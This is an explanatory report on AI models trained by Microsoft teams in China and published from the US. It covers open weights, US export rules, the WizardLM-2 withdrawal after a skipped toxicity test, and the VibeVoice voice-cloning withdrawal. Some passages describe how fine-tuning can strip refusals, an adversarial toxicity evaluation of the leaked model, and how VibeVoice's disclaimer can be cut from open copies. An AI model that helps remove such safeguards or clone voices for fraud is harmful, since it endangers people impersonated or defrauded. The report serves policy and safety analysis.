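# AI models built by research teams in China and released by US companies: safety review, export controls and jurisdiction

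## How a model can be made in one country and released from another

Some artificial intelligence models are built by researchers in China and released under the name of a US company. The best-known examples come from Microsoft, which founded its regional research organisation, Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing in 1998. *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an article published in The Dispatch soon after the launch of ChatGPT, put the organisation's staff at more than 300 scientists and engineers and called it Microsoft's largest research and development centre outside the United States. A team at the Beijing lab trains a model, and Microsoft, which is based in Redmond, Washington, releases the files publicly, typically on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where people almost anywhere can download them.

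In this report, the development team is the people who train or modify the model, wherever they are and whoever employs them. The releasing company is the firm under whose name and account the model is published. The distinction matters more when the two are in different countries, because it is then harder to tell who should test the model, whose law governs the files in transit, and who could have stopped a bad release. Microsoft faced this problem in April 2024, when it withdrew the language model WizardLM-2 within hours of publication because the developers had missed a required safety test.

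### Open weights and why a release is final

Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is useful. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model. It then sees incoming requests and can add filters, change the model or switch it off. With open weights, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in roughly twenty minutes.

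Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The computation required for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) processed. If the original training used two trillion tokens and the fine-tuning uses 200 million, the fine-tuning takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation. A small team can therefore turn somebody else's base model into a noticeably different one that is better at mathematics or coding, for example. The same method can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into the model, and the developer cannot prevent this.

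A company that releases open weights cannot withdraw them as it could an online service. Deleting the download page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect the copies people already have. Those copies run without any connection to the company, and their owners can upload them elsewhere. A licence may forbid this, but it only gives the company grounds to sue, not a way to get the files back. Any check meant to prevent harm therefore has to take place before the weights are uploaded.

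### Three separate checks

Three checks can apply to a model on its way to the public, and people often confuse them.

The release review consists of the tests and approvals that the company requires before it publishes a model. It checks whether the model could cause harm, for example by explaining how to build a weapon or imitating a real person's voice. Managers or an internal board decide, using the company's ordinary authority over its staff and accounts. At Microsoft, according to press reports, a body called the Deployment Safety Board has this role. The company reviews the model after training and before uploading it. The company can make the review as strict or as loose as it likes, within any safety law that applies.

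Governments use export controls to decide whether a given piece of technology may go to a given place or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian and dual-use goods and technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These controls can apply to every transfer, including transfers made months before a finished model exists. A model's safety does not settle whether it needs a licence.

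Government testing is voluntary so far. The federal tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre evaluates models before and after public release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block.

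Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may also voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A classified benchmark of cyber capability is to determine which models are covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Latham & Watkins stresses in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order does not create a licensing or pre-clearance regime. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly where the threshold is, but a small model that a Beijing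 team fine-tunes from public weights would probably fall well below it.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the federal testing centre had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. The same month two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications, and could generally deploy them only after acting on the agency's recommendations. Unless Congress passes such a law, federal testing before release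 depends on the company's agreement.

### What the US rules mean by an export

Export control needs the closest reading of the three, because the EAR give everyday words unusual meanings. The definitions below come from BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, and from BIS's defined terms in part 772, except for the last row, which comes from eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
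|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including by electronic transmission | An engineer in Redmond sends unpublished training code to the Beijing team |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Beijing team forwards that code to an office in Singapore |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | A Chinese citizen on a work visa reads the code on a colleague's screen in Redmond |
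| Foreign person | Anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee; also a firm neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there | The colleague on a work visa is a foreign person; a Chinese citizen with a green card is not |
| Published exclusion | Unclassified technology or software that is available to the public, without restrictions on passing it on, is outside the EAR | Weights on an open download page that anyone may copy and share |

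A transfer that fits one of these definitions may still need no licence. BIS warns that being "subject to the EAR" is different from needing a licence, which depends on other parts of the regulations. Items that are not on the Commerce Control List, which sets out specifically controlled goods and technology, are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without one. Model weights had their own entry on the list until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with most of a January 2025 rule that it had already declined to enforce, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

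A transfer abroad between two offices of one company can still be an export, because BIS does not include such transfers in its list of activities that fall outside the definition. A file sent from Redmond to Beijing has legally left the country even if it stays on Microsoft's own network. A laboratory incorporated as a Chinese company would normally be a foreign person itself. The EAR also use "foreign national" as a synonym for "foreign person", so the term excludes a US permanent resident from China, who would be a foreign national in ordinary speech. The category is otherwise wide, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include tourists, students, scholars and businesspeople in it.

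The published exclusion, which matters most for open weights, requires that the public be able to obtain the material and pass it on without restriction. Weights fit this wording less well if they are given only to approved applicants or if their licence forbids sharing them. Some encryption software and some files for making firearms stay controlled even after publication. The exclusion also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers send to domestic or foreign co-authors with the intention of publishing, which includes much of what two laboratories exchange daily while writing a paper together. The section contains no procedure for undoing a publication, so a company that deletes its page within hours probably does not bring the copies back under the EAR.

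### One model from data to download

Take an invented but typical case: a Beijing team fine-tunes a model of seven billion parameters, and its US employer releases it.

The team begins by downloading a base model whose weights are already public. US export controls do not apply to this step because of the published exclusion, even if the base model came from a company in California. Training text is rarely a concern either, since the EAR covers information only if it meets BIS's definition of "technology", which is information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. A news archive does not meet that definition, though an internal manual on how to train large models might.

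Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a licence, so the team may train over a network on machines in another country. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The rule of November 2026 departs from that advice. Morrison Foerster report that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computation to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule probably doesn't cover a laboratory whose parent company is based in Washington State, unless BIS treats the subsidiary in China as a company headquartered there.

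While the Beijing team is building the model, the US headquarters may also send it in-house training tools, let it use a stronger unreleased model to generate training examples, or return test results that show how to fix a weakness. Sending unpublished tools or weights to Beijing is an export. BIS does not count the transfer or storage of end-to-end encrypted files as an export, unless someone intentionally stores them in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It is less clear whether remote use of a model that stays on a US server counts. The release review will not catch any of this sharing, because it examines the finished product. Outsiders can also see little of it. The Dispatch found no comprehensive public record of what Microsoft shares with Chinese organisations, and a company spokesperson replied that Microsoft fully complies with US export controls.

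When training ends, the weights are sent the other way, to the reviewers at headquarters. The EAR's definition of an export does not cover files coming into the United States, but China has its own export controls, and complying with one country's rules does not exempt anyone from the other's. Once the weights are on a server in Redmond, they are an item in the United States and so subject to the EAR, whatever their origin. Sending the model back to Beijing for another round of training is therefore an export, even though the team there built it.

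The natural time for the release review is while the model is at headquarters. CAISI could also test the model then, if the company offered it and the centre thought it worth the effort. NIST's announcement makes no exception for models that a company trains abroad, though it is about frontier AI.

Someone then uploads the files, which requires only an account with write permission on the company's page. If members of the development team have such an account, they are still required to follow the release review, but they can upload the files without approval. Once the page is public, the published exclusion applies, and BIS treats a download in Beijing the same as one in Boston.

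After that, the remaining checks can only inform people. CAISI can evaluate the released model. The company can test it again and publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Anyone who fine-tunes the old copy becomes a development team in turn, with no release review unless they choose to set one up.

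## Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 in April 2024

WizardLM-2 was a family of three language models that a Microsoft team in Beijing announced on 15 April 2024. Microsoft took the models down within about a day because the team had skipped a test the company required. By then other people had copied the weights, and copies are still online. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft declined to comment at the time. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the team's own posts, press reports and the surviving files.

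### What the team released

The team went by the name WizardLM, after its first model. That model came out in April 2023 as joint work by Microsoft and Peking University, according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on 70,000 examples produced with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder and more varied ones so that nobody has to write them by hand.

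The team used AI models for more of the work on WizardLM-2, following a procedure described in its release post (WizardLM, 2024). It divided its training data into slices and processed them one at a time. For each slice, language models wrote harder instructions and rewrote the answers several times. A group of models, some of them proprietary, then held simulated chats, graded one another's answers and suggested improvements. The team trained its own model on the results, first on good answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, with automatic graders scoring the output.

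In its post, the team reported two evaluations of capability and no measurements of safety. In one evaluation, human annotators compared answers without knowing which model had produced them. In the other, GPT-4 graded answers to a standard set of questions called MT-Bench.

| Model | Base model | Licence | Team's own comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral-8x22B, from the French company Mistral AI | Apache 2.0 | Slightly behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4 |
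| WizardLM-2 70B | Probably Meta's Llama 2, going by the licence | Llama 2 Community | Better than a June 2023 version of GPT-4 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | Not named in the release post | Apache 2.0 | Comparable with Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, a Chinese model more than four times its size |

Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* preserves the largest model's model card, the description that accompanies the weights, and the card lists the base model. The page links to a re-upload of the 7B model but not of the 70B, which suggests that the team had not yet uploaded the 70B weights when Microsoft stepped in.

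The 8x22B model was too large to copy quickly over a home connection. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x22B* (2024) gives the base model's size as 141 billion parameters, and Willison, in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, gives the download as 281 gigabytes. A fine-tuned version at the same precision is just as big. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take more than six hours, so the people who saved it either started early or had much faster connections.

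Mistral AI released the base model on 10 April and its own chat version on 17 April. Unless the WizardLM team had early access, it had five days to fine-tune, evaluate and publish its largest model by 15 April. The team did not say it missed the test because of haste, but that schedule would have left little time for a review.

### From announcement to withdrawal

Sources disagree about the day of release. The Information, the news outlet that broke the story, said Tuesday, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team dated its post Monday 15 April, and OctoAI, a US company that rented out access to AI models and hosted this one, also gave Monday.

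The announcement on X, which WizardLM linked from Hugging Face, was posted at 15:47 UTC on Monday, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's address. It was 23:47 in Beijing, so the release fell on Monday there too. The team apologized on Tuesday, and most of the models' time online also fell on Tuesday in Beijing.

| Event | UTC | Beijing | Redmond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face collection page for the weights created (inferred from its address) | Mon 14:57 | Mon 22:57 | Mon 07:57 |
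| Announcement on X | Mon 15:47 | Mon 23:47 | Mon 08:47 |
| Web archive captures the release post, still online | Mon 22:12 | Tue 06:12 | Mon 15:12 |

The time in the top row is less certain than the others. The collection's address ends in a common type of identifier whose first eight characters record its creation time. If Hugging Face follows that convention, the page existed 50 minutes before the announcement. The time in the bottom row comes from a re-uploaded copy of Microsoft's model card, which links to the archived capture. The capture shows that the post was still up about six and a half hours after the announcement. The weights were on a different site and could have been removed earlier.

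The exact hour of the withdrawal is not on record. 404 Media reported that Microsoft deleted the model after a few hours. A year later, Wiggers (2025) wrote in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* that the model had been available for only a day. Slashdot readers were discussing the removal by noon on Tuesday, so it was available for about a day at most.

Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the apology that the team posted on X on 16 April. The team wrote that months had passed since its last release, so it was "unfamiliar with the new release process" and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. It said it was completing the test quickly and promised to re-release the model as soon as possible.

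Microsoft removed older WizardLM models along with the new ones, according to Wiggers, though people had been using the older models for months. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, complained that the older models had together been downloaded more than 100,000 times a month and that their removal broke a number of open-source projects. The removal probably hurt users of the older models more than people who wanted the new ones.

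After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, people could find copies almost at once. Several people had re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Android Authority found a link to a list of mirrors in WizardLM's Discord channel. The Apache 2.0 licence allows redistribution, so a person who had downloaded the 8x22B or 7B model in good faith had some reason to think that sharing it was lawful. The copy on Hugging Face under the account name alpindale showed 9,808 downloads in one recent month. Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers, also hosts a copy, *WizardLM 2*, which its uploader labelled as the original release of 15 April.

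### Which part of Microsoft the team worked for

All the accounts place the team in China, some specifically in Beijing, but they differ on which part of Microsoft it belonged to. The Information's report, as quoted by Slashdot, placed the researchers in Microsoft Research Asia. The model card lists the developer as "WizardLM@Microsoft AI", and Wiggers also called the team a Microsoft AI research group. Microsoft had set up a division named Microsoft AI in March 2024 to run consumer products such as Copilot and Bing.

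The card is stronger evidence than a press description because it contains the team's own label from the time of the release. The team therefore more likely belonged to Microsoft AI than to the research laboratory. Some doubt remains because people also use "Microsoft AI" loosely for any AI work at the company, and the card lists no division head or office.

Whether the team belonged to Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory or to a product group affects how a repeat could be prevented. A limit that Microsoft places on the laboratory, or a law that closed such laboratories, would not necessarily apply to a product team in the same city. It also affects which habits the team brought to the release, because product groups usually put a model inside a service, where they can still correct mistakes after launch.

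### How Microsoft reviews a model before release

Microsoft has described its review process in several public documents, and an unnamed employee described it to The Information. The two accounts differ somewhat, including on which body is in charge.

In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board as a joint body with OpenAI and said the two companies had set up its processes in 2021. The board dealt with frontier models, the most capable of their time. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff gave the board a file on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, with results from adversarial testing where appropriate. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product. GPT-4 went through the board's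 process.

According to The Information's report on Slashdot, the employee gave a broader account, in which the board had to approve any AI model before publication and tested whether the model could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

A joint board for frontier models would have had little reason to review a seven-billion-parameter fine-tune. It is less clear whether the 8x22B model would have qualified, because its developers claimed that it came close to GPT-4 and Microsoft has not said where the thresholds lay. The employee may have used the board's name for a wider internal process. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes such a process under the heading "deployment safety", without mentioning OpenAI. Before release, teams reviewed their risk management with experts from across the company, who could add requirements.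 Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. A process this wide would explain why a fine-tuned model needed approval, though Microsoft has not confirmed which body should have given it.

These reviews are based on the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building and releasing AI. The company wrote the standard in 2019, updated it in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. The requirements in force in April 2024 were therefore fairly recent, which fits the team's description of the process as "new".

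Microsoft restructured the Standard again in the year to mid-2026. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the change in early September. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a team now first identifies its type of technology and answers a few factual questions, which software uses to select the requirements. The team lists the risks, measures them with standard tests and reduces the ones it finds. Microsoft's AI Red Team, specialists who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, examines new or high-impact technology. Reviewers then examine the evidence before release. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026. A separate Sensitive Uses review covers AI that could injure people, restrict their rights or affect their legal status or life opportunities.

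Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, is much narrower. It covers advanced capabilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft updated it in early 2026 to match new regulation and to explain how it tracks risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. The company said the update was for transparency and did not change its operational policy.

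| Rule or body | What brings a model under it | Would it apply to a small fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Deployment Safety Board, as Microsoft described it in 2023 | The model crosses a capability threshold agreed with OpenAI | Probably not |
| Deployment Safety Board, as an employee described it in 2024 | Any publication of an AI model | Yes |
| Responsible AI Standard | Microsoft develops or deploys the model | Yes |
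| Sensitive Uses review | A foreseeable use or misuse could cause one of the listed harms | Only if its likely uses meet that test |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Capabilities that could endanger national security or public safety at scale | Probably not |

All of these thresholds are Microsoft's own. The legal ones are separate and mostly depend on how much computation the developer used.

In practice, Microsoft applies the Standard to small, open-weight models too. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft counts every release of Phi, its family of small open models, among those it reviewed. It also gives Fara-7B, a small open-weight model that operates a computer, as an example of evaluation and testing before release.

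The review could involve repeated testing and retraining, as it did for Microsoft's Phi-3 models, also released in April 2024. Microsoft describes a cycle in which developers trained the model on safety examples and ran automated evaluations, and then a red team tried to provoke harmful output. The developers turned the weaknesses into new training examples and started again. After several rounds, harmful content had fallen by an average of 75 per cent. WizardLM-2 may have needed one more test rather than the whole cycle, since its team wrote of missing a single item.

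### What a toxicity test measures

A toxicity test measures how often a model produces abusive, threatening or obscene language. The tester gives the model a set of prompts that may elicit such language, and a second program, the detector, scores each response. A widely used set, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of the beginnings of sentences taken from web pages.

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour blocked my drive again, and I told him he was". One model continues with "being inconsiderate, and he moved the car", which the detector scores at 0.05 on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Another model continues with a string of insults and scores 0.92. If the tester has set the limit at 0.5, only the polite continuation passes. If 35 of a model's responses to 1,000 such prompts fail, its pass rate is 96.5 per cent.

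The result depends on the prompts, the detector and the limit, so pass rates from different testers are hard to compare. It is also weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous in other ways. Polite, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would probably pass, while a history lesson that quotes a racist slogan might fail. A test of written text would also miss the risks of a speech model such as VibeVoice, which Microsoft withdrew in September 2025.

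Microsoft has not published the toxicity test that the WizardLM team missed. If the employee's description of the board's work is right, the test may have covered violent and disturbing content as well as rude language.

### OctoAI's test of the leaked model

Two days after the release, OctoAI and Vijil, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, published the results of an outside test they had run together. Both had a commercial interest in the outcome, since OctoAI was already offering the 8x22B model to customers and Vijil was advertising its service, though they published the pass rates for each category.

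The testers sent 9,900 prompts to WizardLM-2 8x22B, to its base model Mixtral-8x22B, and to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older and smaller assistant from Mistral AI. The base model had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, from a model built to generate attacks and from human red-teamers, and the testers used a detector to classify the answers. The figures below are pass rates in per cent.

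| Type of prompt | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral-8x22B base | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 | 1,000 |
| Profanity | 96.4 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 1,000 |
| Severe toxicity | 97.4 | 79.8 | 96.8 | 1,000 |
| Attacks on identity | 100 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 1,000 |
| Flirtation | 99.4 | 93.0 | 99.3 | 1,000 |
| Sexually explicit | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 1,000 |
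| Threats | 100 | 96.6 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial attacks | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Continuation of a text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,850 |
| Total as published | 98.33 | 89.46 | 92.93 | 9,900 |

The clearest finding is that WizardLM-2 did better than its base model. On the insult prompts, 35 of its answers failed, compared with 244 of the base model's. The fine-tuning may have caused this unintentionally, because much of the training data came from other assistants that were already polite. The improvement is not much of an achievement, however, because developers have usually not yet trained a base model to avoid such language.

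Mixtral 8x7B Instruct is the fairer comparison, but its published total is wrong. The totals for the other two models are plain averages of the nine category scores. The same calculation gives Mixtral 98.49, not 92.93, which puts it slightly ahead of WizardLM-2. If each prompt counts equally instead, WizardLM-2 is slightly ahead, with 112 failures in 9,900 prompts against Mixtral's 136. The two models were about equally polite, and the apparent lead of more than five points for WizardLM-2, which OctoAI was hosting, comes from the error in Mixtral's total.

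WizardLM-2 had the lowest score on the adversarial prompts, which are the ones most like a deliberate attempt at misuse. But there were only 50 of these prompts, and it failed two, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent.

The 8x22B model would therefore probably have passed Microsoft's toxicity test if that test resembled Vijil's. The comparison did not include the 7B model. OctoAI's test does not cover help with weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft could not have known even the toxicity results when the weights went online.

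### Whether the team's location caused the lapse

The team said it missed the test because the process was new and it had not released anything for months. Much of the coverage instead emphasised that the researchers were in Beijing, which suggests that a team nearer headquarters would not have missed it. The team had an interest in excusing an embarrassing mistake, but other evidence supports its explanation. During 2024 Microsoft introduced an internal tool that brought its AI requirements together in one workflow, and in mid-September it added a dashboard to track whether teams across the company had completed them. In April, therefore, headquarters may have had no central way to notice that a team had missed a step, wherever the team was.

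Distance could still have contributed, because staff in Redmond might hear about a new rule in conversation long before colleagues in Beijing read about it. The time difference is a weaker explanation, because the announcement went out at 08:47 Redmond time on a working day, when the team could have reached reviewers there.

A more direct cause appears to be that whoever uploaded the weights to Microsoft's Hugging Face account could publish in the company's name before the review was complete. If Microsoft had required a reviewer to approve each upload, the omission would have been found before the weights were public. This requirement would work equally well for teams in China and in Redmond.

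Microsoft had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board before, in a case with no known connection to China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval (Roose 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

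Microsoft at first denied this. In the early version of the article, which NZ Herald republished, company spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He reversed the denial after publication. In the updated article, he said Bing had run "a small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

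Later reports agree that the GPT-4 test in India lacked approval. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an independent member of OpenAI's board heard about the test only from an employee, after a board meeting. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises a New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam also says Microsoft's confirmation came after the New Yorker article of April 2026. That must be a mistake, since the updated New York Times article from 2024 already includes Shaw's correction.

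The Indian test was in some ways the more serious breach, because it involved the kind of model the two companies had created the board for, and users encountered it without knowing. But Microsoft could have ended the test at any time, whereas it could not recall the WizardLM-2 weights.

The two cases show that a review can go wrong even when the team is not in Beijing. Determining whether teams in Beijing miss reviews more often would require the number of releases and missed reviews at each site, but Microsoft does not break down its total of 1,300 cases for 2024 by country. If the WizardLM team belonged to Microsoft AI, the two lapses also have a division in common, because Bing joined it in March 2024. The shared division is at least as plausible a link as geography, though two incidents are too few to establish either.

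### No re-release, and the move to Tencent

The re-release that the team promised appears never to have happened. Wiggers did not mention one when he recounted the episode in May 2025, and the copies in circulation come from other people's accounts. Their model card still describes the technical paper as "upcoming". The release post, which The Information described as deleted in April 2024, is readable again on the team's own site, but it does not re-release the weights. Neither the team nor Microsoft is known to have published the result of the missing test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models failed it or Microsoft lost interest.

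On 13 May 2025 Can Xu, a senior researcher who had led several WizardLM projects, announced on X that he and the team had left Microsoft to join Hunyuan, an AI development group at Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat. Wiggers could not establish how many people had moved or when. The team had already released a model there, Hunyuan-TurboS 0416. If the number is a date, as it often is in model names, at least some of them were working for Tencent by mid-April 2025, a year after the apology. Microsoft's release review no longer applied to their new models. Anyone who found a problem in the surviving copies of WizardLM-2 would have to raise it with Microsoft, which had withdrawn the model and no longer employed the team's leaders.

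## Microsoft's withdrawal of the VibeVoice speech model in September 2025

VibeVoice is a text-to-speech model that Microsoft published with open weights on 25 August 2025 and partly withdrew within eleven days. It turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers and can give each speaker the voice of a real person. Microsoft blamed the withdrawal on what members of the public did with the model after its release, whereas the WizardLM-2 team had missed a required test.

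### How the model copies a voice

The user supplies a script and, for each speaker, a recording of the voice to imitate. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program called an acoustic tokenizer compresses the recordings into short series of numbers. These go before the script in one long sequence, with labels that match each voice to its lines. A language model reads the sequence and predicts what the next moment of speech should be like. A smaller network then produces that moment in compressed form by refining random noise in ten steps, and a decoder expands the result into sound.

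The tokenizer's strong compression makes long recordings possible. It uses 7.5 units per second of speech, while Encodec, a popular alternative, uses 600 at its higher-quality setting. Ninety minutes of speech therefore takes 40,500 units. The script adds about half as many again, bringing the total to roughly 61,000, which just fits within the 65,536 tokens the model can handle at once. With Encodec, the audio alone would take more than three million.

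Cloning is thus the normal way to choose a speaker in VibeVoice. Peng and colleagues used another network to measure how closely each imitation matched the original voice, and they counted a closer match as a better result. In long conversations, the larger of their two models scored 0.692, the highest among the systems they compared on similarity, and the smaller one scored 0.548.

A good voice imitation lets a caller pose as a relative who needs money, a manager ordering a payment or a customer of a bank that verifies identity by voice. Microsoft had already faced this problem with VALL-E 2, which could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. Its developers considered it too dangerous to release, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), a machine-written summary of press coverage.

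### The team and the base model

The paper lists the authors' affiliation only as Microsoft Research, which has laboratories in several countries, but the contact author, Furu Wei, leads the General Artificial Intelligence group at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Furu Wei*. The group's Microsoft Research page, *General Artificial Intelligence*, lists VibeVoice among its models, along with VALL-E, the forerunner of the model that Microsoft held back. Some of the thirteen authors may have worked elsewhere, but the link to the Beijing laboratory is firmer than for WizardLM-2, whose team may have belonged to a product division.

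The researchers built VibeVoice on the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model that PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* identifies as Alibaba's. Those counts exclude the tokenizers and the network that produces the audio, so the smaller VibeVoice model has about 2.7 billion parameters in total. Its weights take up 5.41 gigabytes.

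### Release, withdrawal and later versions

The front page of the project's GitHub repository, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), carries a notice dated 5 September. Microsoft wrote that it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" after the release. It did not explain what people had done, how many cases it knew of or how it had found them. In a mirrored copy of the model's documentation, *VibeVoice TTS*, the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" replace the installation instructions, but the notice mentions only "instances", so the scale of the misuse remains unclear.

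Microsoft later reworded the notice but kept its date. In a December 2025 copy of the page, also titled Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". By May 2026, Microsoft had changed the notice to say that it had removed the text-to-speech code. This may have been a routine update, since the repository was open again and contained other models. It also removed a condition that Microsoft could hardly have met once people had their own copies.

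Microsoft took down the code and the larger model and switched off the public demonstration. But in August 2026 its Hugging Face page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the weight files the team had uploaded a year earlier.

Microsoft has not explained why it treated the two sizes differently. It may have done so because the larger model imitates voices better in long conversations. But a fraudulent phone call needs only a few short sentences, which the smaller model handles well. In a separate test on short English recordings, Peng and colleagues measured the smaller model's voice similarity at 0.689, third among six systems.

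From December 2025 Microsoft published models that did less with other people's voices:

| Date | Release | Can the user add a new voice? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | VibeVoice-TTS: smaller model (about 90 minutes of speech) and larger model (about 45 minutes) | Yes, from a recording |
| 3 December 2025 | VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B: about ten minutes of speech in a single voice, starting after about 0.3 seconds | Only by asking Microsoft's team |
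| 9 to 16 December 2025 | More ready-made voices for the Realtime model, in nine languages and 11 English styles | Same as above |
| 21 January 2026 | VibeVoice-ASR: turns up to 60 minutes of speech into text and notes who spoke when | No, because it produces only text |

Microsoft's *VibeVoice-ASR* (2026) shows that the speech-to-text model was in the company's Azure catalogue for business customers by March 2026. Microsoft had planned to offer the original speech model to the same customers. Its August 2025 round-up, *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), listed VibeVoice as "coming soon".

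### The safeguards, and how they fare in an open copy

Microsoft's model card, *VibeVoice*, survives in a copy that somebody made after the withdrawal. It lists limits on use and three technical safeguards: a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and a log of requests. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* presents the model as newly available and also describes the disclaimer and the watermark, so Microsoft probably announced at least those two at release. It is unclear whether the published code contained any of the three.

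Microsoft restricted VibeVoice to research. It prohibited imitating real people without their explicit, recorded consent, presenting synthetic audio as genuine, and converting voices live during calls. These limits depend on users choosing to obey them. Their legal force is also doubtful, because Microsoft released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute software almost without conditions. The model card states that the release is not licensed for the prohibited uses, and a court might have to decide whether the card or the licence prevails, though fraud is illegal in either case.

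According to the model card, the software automatically adds a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", to every audio file. This would warn an ordinary listener, but anyone can cut it out with a free audio editor, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can also try to delete the instruction that adds it.

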